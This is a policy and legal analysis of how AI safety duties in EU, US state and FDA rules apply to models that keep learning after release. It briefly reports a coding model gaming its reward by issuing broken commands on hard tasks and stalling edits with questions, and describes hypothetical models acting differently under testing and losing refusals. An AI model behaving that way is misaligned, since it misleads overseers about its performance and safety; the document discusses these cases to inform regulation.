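# Drafting AI safety duties for systems that keep learning after release

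## What happens to a safety duty when an AI system keeps learning?

An AI safety duty is a legal obligation to look for the dangers of an AI system and act on the findings. A common form requires a developer to test a model before offering it to the public and to keep a record of the results. Such duties are mostly written on the assumption that the system people use is the same one that was tested. Some AI systems now keep learning after release, so the system people use in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in January. A developer who fully met the duty in January may therefore have done little to protect anyone in June.

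### How developers make, test and release a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn its input into text. During training, a computer gives the model examples to imitate or tasks to attempt, scores the output, and adjusts the weights to make better output more likely. When the developer is satisfied, training stops and the weights stay fixed. Release means letting people use the trained model, often over the internet from the developer's own machines. Many of these models are general-purpose, meaning they can do many tasks and have no single intended purpose.

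Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freezing is easy to overlook. To update a released model, developers collect feedback, train a new version away from the public, test it and swap it in. Between swaps, nothing a user types changes the weights. A tester can therefore evaluate a snapshot, meaning a saved and dated copy of the system, and be fairly confident that the result also applies to the product.

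Safety test methods rely on the model staying fixed. Testers put fixed sets of questions to a snapshot of the model, or have specialists try to coax dangerous answers out of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a newer method, in which researchers took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, kept the opening of each, and had a candidate model write the next reply. The replies gave a useful forecast of how often the candidate would misbehave once people were using it, but the forecast applies only to the candidate with the weights it had when tested.

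Continual learning is learning that continues after release, so that ordinary use changes the system's later behaviour. In the strict sense, the term covers only learning that changes the system's weights. Barez gives the example of CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Continual learning is useful because a frozen CodeBot that finished training in January lacks information about a software library published in March, and it will repeat a mistake that the same user has corrected many times. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which is a network's tendency to overwrite old skills as it acquires new ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, give this as the reason why present language models are largely static. Forgetting is also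 a safety problem, because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other skills and can fade in the same way.

### Changed weights and stored memory

Many chatbots already appear to learn because they remember things about their users. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, Anthropic's assistant Claude does this by keeping notes in a separate database and looking them up later; its weights don't change. An operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a model's weights. Memory can still change behaviour a good deal. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) a store of written lessons from its past work without changing its weights. The agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as a version with a fixed reference library when it was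 told only whether each finished task was right or wrong, and 2.6 times as often when it was given corrections afterwards. With corrections, it also solved about a quarter of the tasks that the fixed version never solved.

A statute can easily cover retraining but miss changes to an agent's stored lessons, or the reverse. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) defines a model as the computation that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models together with the interface and configuration around them. A law that requires new tests whenever a developer "modifies the model" would cover retraining but not an agent that adds to its store of lessons, even if the agent's behaviour has changed more. Writing "system" instead of "model" can cover both, but then the drafter has to decide whether every saved note counts as a modification.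 A rule about deleting stored user records could cover the saved notes but miss what a model learned from those records through retraining.

### How far learning after release has gone by late 2026

The clearest commercial example is Cursor, which makes programming tools. It first retrained a model called Tab on data from live use. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described doing the same with Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Each cycle starts with billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or coming back with a complaint, into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all of Composer's weights, checks the new version for regressions with its own test suites,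 and releases it if it passes. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

In a live comparison, edits by the retrained Composer 1.5 persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and the figures are Cursor's own. Jackson and colleagues mention no outside tester and no safety tests other than the regression suites.

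Trajectory, a startup whose founders worked at Google DeepMind, Apple and the coding company Windsurf, sells a similar service. It retrains models for business customers on feedback from their use. The trade outlet MediaPost reported that it does so weekly and wants to update models hourly or at every interaction. Its customers include Harvey, which makes legal software, and Decagon, which works in customer support. According to AI Engineer, Trajectory raised a reported $40 million in August 2026. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a research system that collects an agent's live sessions and retrains it behind an ordinary chat interface, so the software that calls the model doesn't have to change when the weights do.

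There is less evidence about the large laboratories. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that Google was exploring whether models could go on learning after training. A month later he still described current models as largely frozen (Gaurav, 2026). The one contrary report is from AIgazine, which wrote in early 2026 that Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model from Elon Musk's company xAI, went through a weekly cycle of collecting user feedback, learning from it and checking the result before release. AIgazine is a weak source, and its description doesn't make clear whether the weekly learning changed the weights. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, a large laboratory, but it did not say that this model would learn from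 users after release.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. In January 2026 Barez thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, the most capable of their day. Both statements have held up fairly well, if read narrowly. Wilf-Townsend knew that Cursor was already updating Tab several times a day, but was writing only about general-purpose models. In September 2026 Beren Millidge, technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, still described continual learning as a problem to solve (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

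The version of continual learning that has reached the market is frequent retraining under the developer's control, in work such as coding where users' reactions are quick and easy to interpret. Whether this counts as continual learning is debatable. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's new releases from their definition, and Composer's weights presumably don't change during the five hours between releases. The label hardly matters for a safety duty, because if a test takes longer than the gap between versions, the version being tested will be replaced before the test is finished.

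### The four parts of a duty

A simple safety duty might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it and to publish the results. This duty has an object (the model), a trigger (release), evidence that satisfies it (the test results) and a party who owes it (the developer). Continual learning can undermine all four, though how badly depends on who controls the updates.

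Lawmakers often decide which models a duty covers by the computing power used to train them, a rough proxy for what a model can do. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, notes that both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 contain provisions of this kind. If models gain abilities in use, training compute becomes a worse guide to which ones deserve attention. And if each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end model-based regulation altogether. That last argument doesn't apply where a company retrains one shared model, as Cursor does. In that case there are few models at any moment, and the problem is how quickly they replace one another.

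*In-Cell Learning* (2026), an engineering paper, argues that losing certification is a bigger drawback of learning after release than the computing time, because every test report and outside sign-off refers to one exact set of stored weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep updating its weights while the released file stays the same. If a safety duty identified the system by that file, the updated model would count as unchanged.

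Release no longer works as the trigger for a safety duty when a system keeps learning, because release happens only once. Developers used to give each version a name, such as GPT-4-0613, that identified a specific model. Barez asks whether a model that keeps learning becomes a new version after a million interactions, or ten million, and finds no natural boundary. A duty that applies only at first release misses all later changes, but one that applies at every change would fall due several times a day for a product like Composer. The legal test for when a changed system counts as new falls somewhere between these extremes and differs from law to law.

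Continued learning damages a safety duty mostly by making the evidence behind it out of date. Barez writes that an evaluation of a learning system has a half-life, and describes three ways it could decay. CodeBot might pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might become more cautious whenever a conversation resembles a test. Its refusals might also weaken without any attack. Users who object to a refusal are often honest professionals, so a model that learns from user satisfaction is usually rewarded for giving in, and after thousands of such exchanges it refuses less.

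These are thought experiments, but Cursor's account describes milder cases that really happened. At first the company threw out training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer was therefore never penalized for a broken command on a hard task, and it learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of sessions with edits fell until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a trick that might succeed on a benchmark soon leads real users to report a bug. That seems right for faults that annoy users. It's much less reassuring when a model gradually stops refusing harmful requests, since a user who asks for a harmful answer and gets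 it has no reason to complain.

If the developer keeps testing the system after release, Barez worries that the model would learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues would suspend learning during each test, which largely solves this problem. But they consider testing after every update infeasible for systems that change often and differ from user to user. They also warn against relying on automatic monitors that watch a model in use, because developers tune the monitors to the released version and the monitors may miss faults that appear later.

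Learning after release also makes it harder to decide who should owe the duty. Wilf-Townsend gives an example from insurance. A developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race. A software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect or prevent it. Laboratories are the natural target for a duty today because they have both the expertise and the control, but learning in users' hands would separate the two. Wilf-Townsend has the same doubt about rules aimed at companies instead of models. The difficulty mostly goes away when a company hosts the model and runs every update itself. Even then, it may be hard to tell after an accident whether the original training, the later learning or some interaction between them was to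 blame, a problem of proof that Barez raises.

### The coding assistant

Suppose a company hosts a coding assistant for programmers and updates its weights from their feedback every six hours. Everyone uses the same version. A full set of safety tests takes 21 days, and in that time the company makes 84 updates.

Suppose the testers take their snapshot at noon on 1 March. Their report is ready at noon on 22 March, and it describes a version 84 updates old. If they immediately start testing the version then in use, the first report remains the latest until noon on 12 April, when the version it describes is 168 updates old. Even with non-stop testing, the regulator's latest report will therefore always be between 84 and 168 updates out of date. Over a year, the testers finish 17 reports while the company makes 1,460 updates.

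Hiring more testers doesn't shorten the delay. To test every version, the company would need to run 84 full tests at once, and each report would still arrive 84 updates late. The company could instead hold back each update until its tests were complete, but then users would be reacting to a version 84 updates behind the newest one. Jackson and colleagues value their five-hour cycle because the feedback comes from the model being trained, or a version very close to it. Older feedback makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. The need for recent feedback may ease, however. AI Engineer describes Trajectory's research as a way to learn from sessions that arrive after the model has changed.

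After 84 small updates, the old report might still be accurate in every respect that matters, but the company can't know this from the report. It needs some measure of drift, the difference between the current system and the snapshot last tested. Barez's proposed limits on drift are one attempt to provide such a measure. A short test on each version, like Cursor's regression suites, would also help, though it can't cover what takes 21 days to examine.

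Drafters have five main options, each of which is tested below on the coding assistant. A regulator would also need to be able to prove a breach, which is difficult when the feedback, update records and old snapshots are all stored on the company's own machines.

- The regulator approves a change envelope, a set of later changes that the company may make without asking again.
- The regulator licenses the learning procedure, the fixed recipe by which the company selects feedback, trains on it and accepts or rejects the result.
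- The law sets an update cap, which limits how often or how much the assistant may change within a period or between tests.
- The law requires the company to be capable of rollback, that is, of replacing the current version with an earlier snapshot.
- The law places the duty on running the assistant for users, whichever version is running, or on the company and its practices as a whole.

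## When do current AI laws treat a changed system as new?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on when a changed system counts as new. It applies one set of rules to AI systems, which is strictest for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and another to general-purpose models, regardless of what people build on them. Each set has its own test for whether a change is significant. Several American state laws use looser wording and leave more of the judgement to the company.

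### The European test for high-risk systems

Before a company can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. A later change can make that assessment obsolete. The Act's term for such a change is a substantial modification. Article 3(23), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets three conditions:

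1. The change comes after the company has put the system on the market or into service.
2. The company did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
3. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the company had it assessed.

If all three conditions hold, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. Recital 128, an explanatory note to the Act, treats the changed system as a new AI system.

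A new assessment need not repeat every test. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, traces this idea to older EU product law in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Commission's guide to that law lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects of a product that the modification didn't affect. This helps a great deal when an engineer replaces the motor in a machine, but less when a developer retrains a model, because training can adjust all the weights at once, as Cursor's training does, and nobody can tell without testing which behaviours stayed the same.

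Article 43(4) also contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the company "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical means by which the company will keep the system compliant (Annex IV, point 2(f)). It must also include signed and dated test reports that cover those changes (point 2(g)).

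No company can specify in advance the exact weights that its users' feedback will produce, so "pre-determined" must refer to something looser, such as a range within which performance will stay. Schnurr reads the exception as covering learning from users only while the results remain within the limits of the original risk assessment, which means the company sets its own change envelope.

Schnurr calls the width of the envelope a strategic choice for the company, since a broad initial assessment means fewer new ones later. Often no outsider is involved in that choice. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the company carries out the assessment itself under Article 43(2). In those areas, the company also sets the envelope, measures each update against it and decides whether the update falls outside it.

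The duty is stricter where an independent assessor (a "notified body") has certified the system. Under Annex VII, the company must tell the assessor about any intended change that could affect compliance, and about any such change it discovers afterwards. The assessor then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

The wording of the threshold also varies within the Act. Article 3(23) requires that the change affect compliance, while the recital requires only that it *may* do so, and Annex VII that it *could*. The difference is large for a system that changes faster than anyone can test it. Almost any retraining may affect compliance, but a company can't know whether it did until the tests are finished. Recitals help courts interpret an article but don't override it, so the article's narrower wording probably governs companies that assess themselves.

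### Start dates and missing guidance

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The law moved the rules' start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers explained in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee assessments were late. They did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for learning systems.

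The delay could let some learning systems avoid the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Suppose a system enters the market in November 2027 and learns from its users from then on. Its maker could argue that the design has never changed, because the learning procedure is the same and only the weights are different. If a court agreed, the system could change for years without having to meet any of the high-risk requirements. A regulator would reply that a system's design includes its behavior, and both readings seem arguable.

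Guidance could settle some of this, but it is also late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave what companies must do about them to further guidelines. In June 2026 Schnurr described guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, but the Commission does not appear to have published any by early December. Once published, they won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

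### What would make a modification substantial?

Schnurr proposes that the missing guidelines start with the effects of a change. A change would probably affect compliance if it added functions that brought new or greater risks, if it significantly altered how well the system does its job, or if it significantly altered qualities such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where that is feasible. The guidelines would also sort changes by where in the system they occur:

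- the model, for example retraining it on new data or on human feedback;
- the system around the model, such as its tools, data sources and standing instructions;
- the safeguards, such as filters on what goes in and comes out;
- the organisation, for example who oversees the system or monitors it after release.

Lists of changes that do and don't count would complete the guidance, on the pattern of existing EU documents about medical software.

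These criteria would leave a lot open, as one of Schnurr's examples shows. A retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, and its staff periodically retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose and kind of data stay the same, but retraining may slightly change how demographic groups rank relative to each other. Whether that is a substantial modification depends on how big a change is "significant" and on whether the original assessment mentioned retraining.

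Schnurr also recommends generally keeping routine updates outside the regime, because constant updating is normal in the industry and companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. This suits Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input. Schnurr's reading of the legal text doesn't depend on this recommendation.

In a harder example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation will be for a patient, and a second uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it under a change plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores with a different distribution from those its maker tested it on, so its performance may fall even though nobody has changed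 it. Schnurr leaves open who should then be responsible for a new assessment.

Whether a system has changed depends on what counts as part of it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering an agent's stored memories, its adjustments to feedback and what it learns from the text of its current task. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A company can trace drift only if it keeps snapshots, but the Act doesn't specify whether a snapshot should hold only the weights or also the memory store, standing instructions, list of tools and filter settings. Two companies could therefore run identical agents, save different things, and reach opposite conclusions under Article 3(23) about whether their systems had changed.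 Until the law or a technical standard defines the system's state, nobody can measure how far it has moved from the version that passed the assessment.

### The test applied to the coding assistant

Nannini and colleagues sort common types of agent by the laws they are likely to trigger. They place coding agents under the AI Act's transparency rules, and possibly under the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, but not under the high-risk rules. For the coding assistant as it stands, the company can therefore make all 1,460 yearly updates without Article 3(23) applying.

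The answer changes if the company sells a version that marks job applicants' coding tests, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. Suppose its documentation describes an update every six hours and sets two outcome limits. The assistant's marks must agree with those of human examiners at least 90% of the time, and pass rates for men and women of equal skill must differ by no more than two percentage points. The exception for learning systems covers updates that stay within both limits, but not one that lowers agreement to 87%. Such an update very likely affects the accuracy requirement, so the company must carry out a new assessment.

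That works if the company can check both limits before each update goes live. If the check on pass rates is part of the 21-day test, the company will discover a breach 84 updates later. The Act requires a new assessment of the modified system, but by then later updates have replaced that version. Article 43(4) contains no rule on the company's duties for the versions in between.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

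General-purpose models undergo no conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a new one with under the test for high-risk systems. The Commission filled part of this gap in 2025 with guidelines on general-purpose models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work in practice. A company that modifies another's model using at least a third of the computing power that went into training the original is presumed to become the provider of a general-purpose model, with a provider's duties. Those duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold.

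The threshold is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. Endal and colleagues point out that some modifications take little computing power but change a model's behaviour a great deal, and that a company modifying someone else's model may not know how much computing power the original took. The first problem is more serious for a learning system. Teaching a model to refuse less, for example, takes very little computing power compared with the original training.

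The threshold also applies only to a company that modifies another company's model. Under the same guidelines, any changes the original developer makes to its own model after the first large training run count as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the coding assistant's company trained the model itself, no number of updates would make it a new model in this sense.

If the company started from another developer's model, whether it passes the one-third threshold depends on how its updates are counted. If each update uses one ten-thousandth of the original computing power, no single update comes near a third, but together they would pass it after 3,334 updates, or about two years and three months. The threshold as Endal and colleagues report it refers to "a modification", and it isn't clear whether thousands of automatic updates from one pipeline count as one modification or thousands.

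Developers of the most capable models can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed it. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that this explanation no longer holds, for instance because of a serious incident or because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the company causes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before users get the changed model. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets itself, such as intervals of time or amounts of computing power. For its most capable models, it must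 also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions for cases such as a model that hasn't changed.

The coding assistant would come under these commitments only if its model were among the most capable and the company had signed. Each six-hourly update is a deliberate change, so a material one would have to wait 21 days for its full assessment. The company would avoid the wait by concluding that no single update was material, but it would still have to produce the six-monthly report, which would cover about 730 updates.

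Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have instead proposed counting a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. This would cover changes that use too little computing power to reach a computing threshold. Time would again be a problem, however, because someone would have to measure the behaviour of each version.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer sets its own test for when a modified model needs a new report, but must explain that test in a published safety framework.

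Earlier drafts of the California law would have let the Attorney General adjust its definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes and only the Legislature can make them. A California Assembly analysis confirms that lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. If companies settle on a very lenient reading of "substantially modified", no regulator can correct it with a new definition.

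California nearly adopted a numerical test in its earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model just above the main threshold, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is roughly 30% of the original computing power, close to the one-third the EU chose a year later. The same paper notes that all such figures are weak because they use computing power as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

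New York and Illinois now have frameworks inspired by SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). One provision of New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities, even if they had released nothing. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. An annual review suits continual learning better than a trigger tied to a modified version, because it is due however gradually the model changes. A law that uses California's phrase without defining it has the same gap.

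If the coding assistant's model is large enough for SB 53 to apply, the company could in theory owe a transparency report for every six-hourly update, or four a day. In practice, the company would describe these updates as routine in its framework and publish new reports only for named releases. The statute does not clearly forbid this. A programmer reading the January report in June would see no sign that the model had changed about 600 times since.

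Colorado's 2024 AI Act comes closest among American laws to the EU's exception for learning systems. It covers AI discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Some of its duties arise again after an "intentional and substantial modification", which is a deliberate change that creates a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The definition excludes changes from a system's continued learning if they were predetermined in an initial impact assessment and appear in the technical documentation.

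The conditions are nearly those of Article 43(4), except that in Colorado the deployer (the business that uses the system) or its contractor must pre-determine the changes, whereas in the EU the company that makes the system does so. An employer that rents the version of the coding assistant that marks job applicants would have to predict how someone else's model will learn, which is the same mismatch as in Wilf-Townsend's insurance example. The word "deliberate" also excludes bias that a model picks up from its users, since nobody makes that change deliberately.

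The Colorado text is safer to use as an example of drafting than as a statement of current law. The legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, and critics, including Governor Polis, pressed for a rewrite before then. Anyone who wants to rely on the exception should first check that it is still in the act after the 2026 session.

### Many small changes

All these tests are easier to apply to one large change than to many small ones. A company may end up with a very different system without ever triggering a duty, because each update was too small to count. The rules vary in how far they prevent this.

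| Rule | What triggers it | A long run of small changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(23) | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | No express rule for adding changes together |
| EU AI Act, certificates | Expiry after at most four or five years | Reassessed together at renewal, but only for systems with an outside assessor |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Another company's modification using a third of the original computing power | Unclear whether successive updates count as one |
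| EU Code of Practice | A material change, or six months | The six-monthly report covers the total |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Release of a "substantially modified" version | Depends on the developer's own framework |
| California SB 53, coverage | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Later training counts towards the total |
| Colorado's 2024 act | A deliberate change that creates a new risk of discrimination | No express rule for adding changes together |

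Of these laws, only SB 53 explicitly adds up training. To determine whether a model is large enough to be a frontier model, a developer must count the computing power used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose the coding assistant's model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and each update takes another 10<sup>22</sup>. After about 1,000 updates, or 250 days, the model passes 10<sup>26</sup> and the law starts to apply to it. But the total only determines whether the law covers the model. After that, updates can accumulate without limit, and whether they require a new report again depends on the developer's framework.

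Under the other rules, the result depends heavily on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. Suppose the coding assistant refused 98% of clearly harmful requests when it passed its tests, and the company treats a fall of more than one percentage point as substantial. Each update lowers the rate by 0.01 percentage points. If the company compares each version with the one before it, it will never find a substantial change, even though the assistant will refuse only 83.4% of these requests after a year. If it compares each version with the one that passed the tests, it will find a substantial change at update 101, on the 26th day.

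Comparing a system with its previous version also requires impractically large tests to detect small changes. The company would have to send roughly 15 million harmful requests to each version to distinguish a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point from chance at the usual 95% level, compared with about 2,000 for a fall of a full point. So a company could honestly report that it had tested every update and found no measurable difference.

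The AI Act gives a regulator some basis for insisting that an updated system be compared with the version first assessed. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, and Schnurr describes the whole framework as a comparison with an assessed baseline. On that reading, the update that finally takes the system below a requirement is a substantial modification, however small it is. But the definition also refers to "a change" that affects compliance, and a company can argue that update 101 did no more than each of the hundred before it. No court has had to decide the point, because the rules don't yet apply.

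Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic reassessment of whether a series of updates, none of them substantial alone, has amounted to a substantial modification. Schnurr would weigh this against the extra burden on companies and does not propose an interval. For the coding assistant, a reassessment every three months would cover about 365 updates and take 21 days of testing, which seems a modest burden. But the fall in refusals would go undiscovered for more than two months after it passed the threshold.

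A drafter can shorten that delay by writing the limit as a fixed floor, for example by requiring every version to refuse at least 97% of the harmful requests in a given test. The floor stays the same as the system changes, so small declines add up against it, and a company can check each version with a couple of thousand questions. However, the company must identify in advance which results need a floor, which is far easier for a device with one job than for an assistant with thousands.

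## How do medical-device regulators approve changes in advance?

Many medical AI devices do a single job, such as finding a tumour on a scan, so it is fairly easy to specify in advance how well a later version must perform. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. The plan states which changes the manufacturer may make later, how it will test each one, and what results the changed device must achieve. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. An FDA reviewer has to agree to the plan, whereas most companies that rely on Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act will set their own change envelope.

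Without a plan, a maker generally has to apply again before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a median of 162 days between application and decision. The coding assistant would go through 648 updates in that time.

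### From a discussion paper to a statute

In an April 2019 discussion paper on AI software, the FDA first proposed using plans to approve changes in advance. Each plan would have two parts: a list of the planned changes and a protocol for carrying them out. The FDA later made risk assessment a separate part.

Congress gave advance approval of changes a legal basis in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the section lets the agency authorise a plan for changes through either of two existing routes to market. These are premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices, and the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker doesn't have to file again for changes consistent with it. The section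 covers all medical devices, with or without AI.

Under the 510(k) route, regulators judge each new device against an older one, so small differences could add up from one product to the next. If the older device has a change plan, Section 515C requires the applicant to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a version that no reviewer had examined could become the standard for the next product.

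The FDA gives the practical detail in guidance. It published a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The current version is the August 2025 reissue, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as before and also covers De Novo requests, the route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The guidance doesn't bind makers or the FDA. A maker can propose a plan in another form, or do without one and keep applying for each significant change.

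### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from the changed device. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, sorts the changes that the FDA usually accepts into three types:

- better measured performance, for example after retraining on new data;
- new inputs, or compatibility with more hardware and software;
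- some changes to how people use the device and how it performs in that use.

Every change in a plan should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. Minor changes don't belong in a plan, because the manufacturer can make them without an application. A plan also can't give a device a new intended use. For example, if a bedside monitor raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, a plan could let the manufacturer retrain it to give fewer false alarms, but not turn it into a tool for choosing drugs. The FDA has no complete list of acceptable changes between minor changes and new intended uses, and leaves the decision to the team reviewing the device.

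The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out the changes. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect, label and store new data, and which data it will use for training and which for testing.
- **Retraining:** which steps of the training process may change, and by what method.
- **Performance evaluation:** which tests a new version must take, and what results count as a pass.
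- **Update procedures:** how a new version will reach users, and how the maker will tell them about it.

Every change in the description needs its own methods and measures in the protocol, so a maker can't list "retraining on new data" and decide later what counts as a good result.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the tests in the protocol limit those risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. With any of the changes made, the device must remain as safe and effective as the version without them. Every later version is therefore compared with the same fixed baseline, which most of the AI laws discussed above don't clearly provide.

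The guidance doesn't rule out automatic updates. According to Carvalho, the maker should state whether software, a person, or both will install a change. In principle, a plan could cover a device that retrains itself overnight and installs the result if it passes its tests. The FDA reviewer would have to be satisfied beforehand that those tests were good enough to run without human supervision.

The plan should also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local changes, which depend on where the device is used. For example, a hospital's version might adapt to that hospital's scanners and patients. Local changes can make a device more accurate at its site, but they create more versions to test and leave fewer patients to test each one on.

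### What happens if the maker departs from the plan?

A plan binds the maker to a method as well as a result. Suppose a plan allows retraining on scans from three listed types of scanner and requires the new version to detect at least 85% of tumours. A version that detects 84% does not comply, and neither does one that detects 90% but was also trained on scans from a fourth type of scanner. If a version misses the target and the maker doesn't release it, the maker hasn't breached the plan, because the plan restricts only what goes into the device on the market.

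The FDA has the maker check whether the plan lists the change, and whether the maker carried it out by the plan's methods and reached the required performance. If both conditions are met, the maker records the change and its reasoning in its own quality system and releases the new version. Otherwise, the ordinary rules on device changes apply. These usually require a new application, since a plan contains only changes that would have needed one without it. Under the Act, a device sold without a required application is misbranded or adulterated, and the FDA can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale.

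The maker normally needs to file a new application to change the plan itself, too. The FDA authorises each plan for a specific version of the device, so if the maker significantly changes the device in a way the plan doesn't list, it has to ask the FDA to establish the plan again for the changed device.

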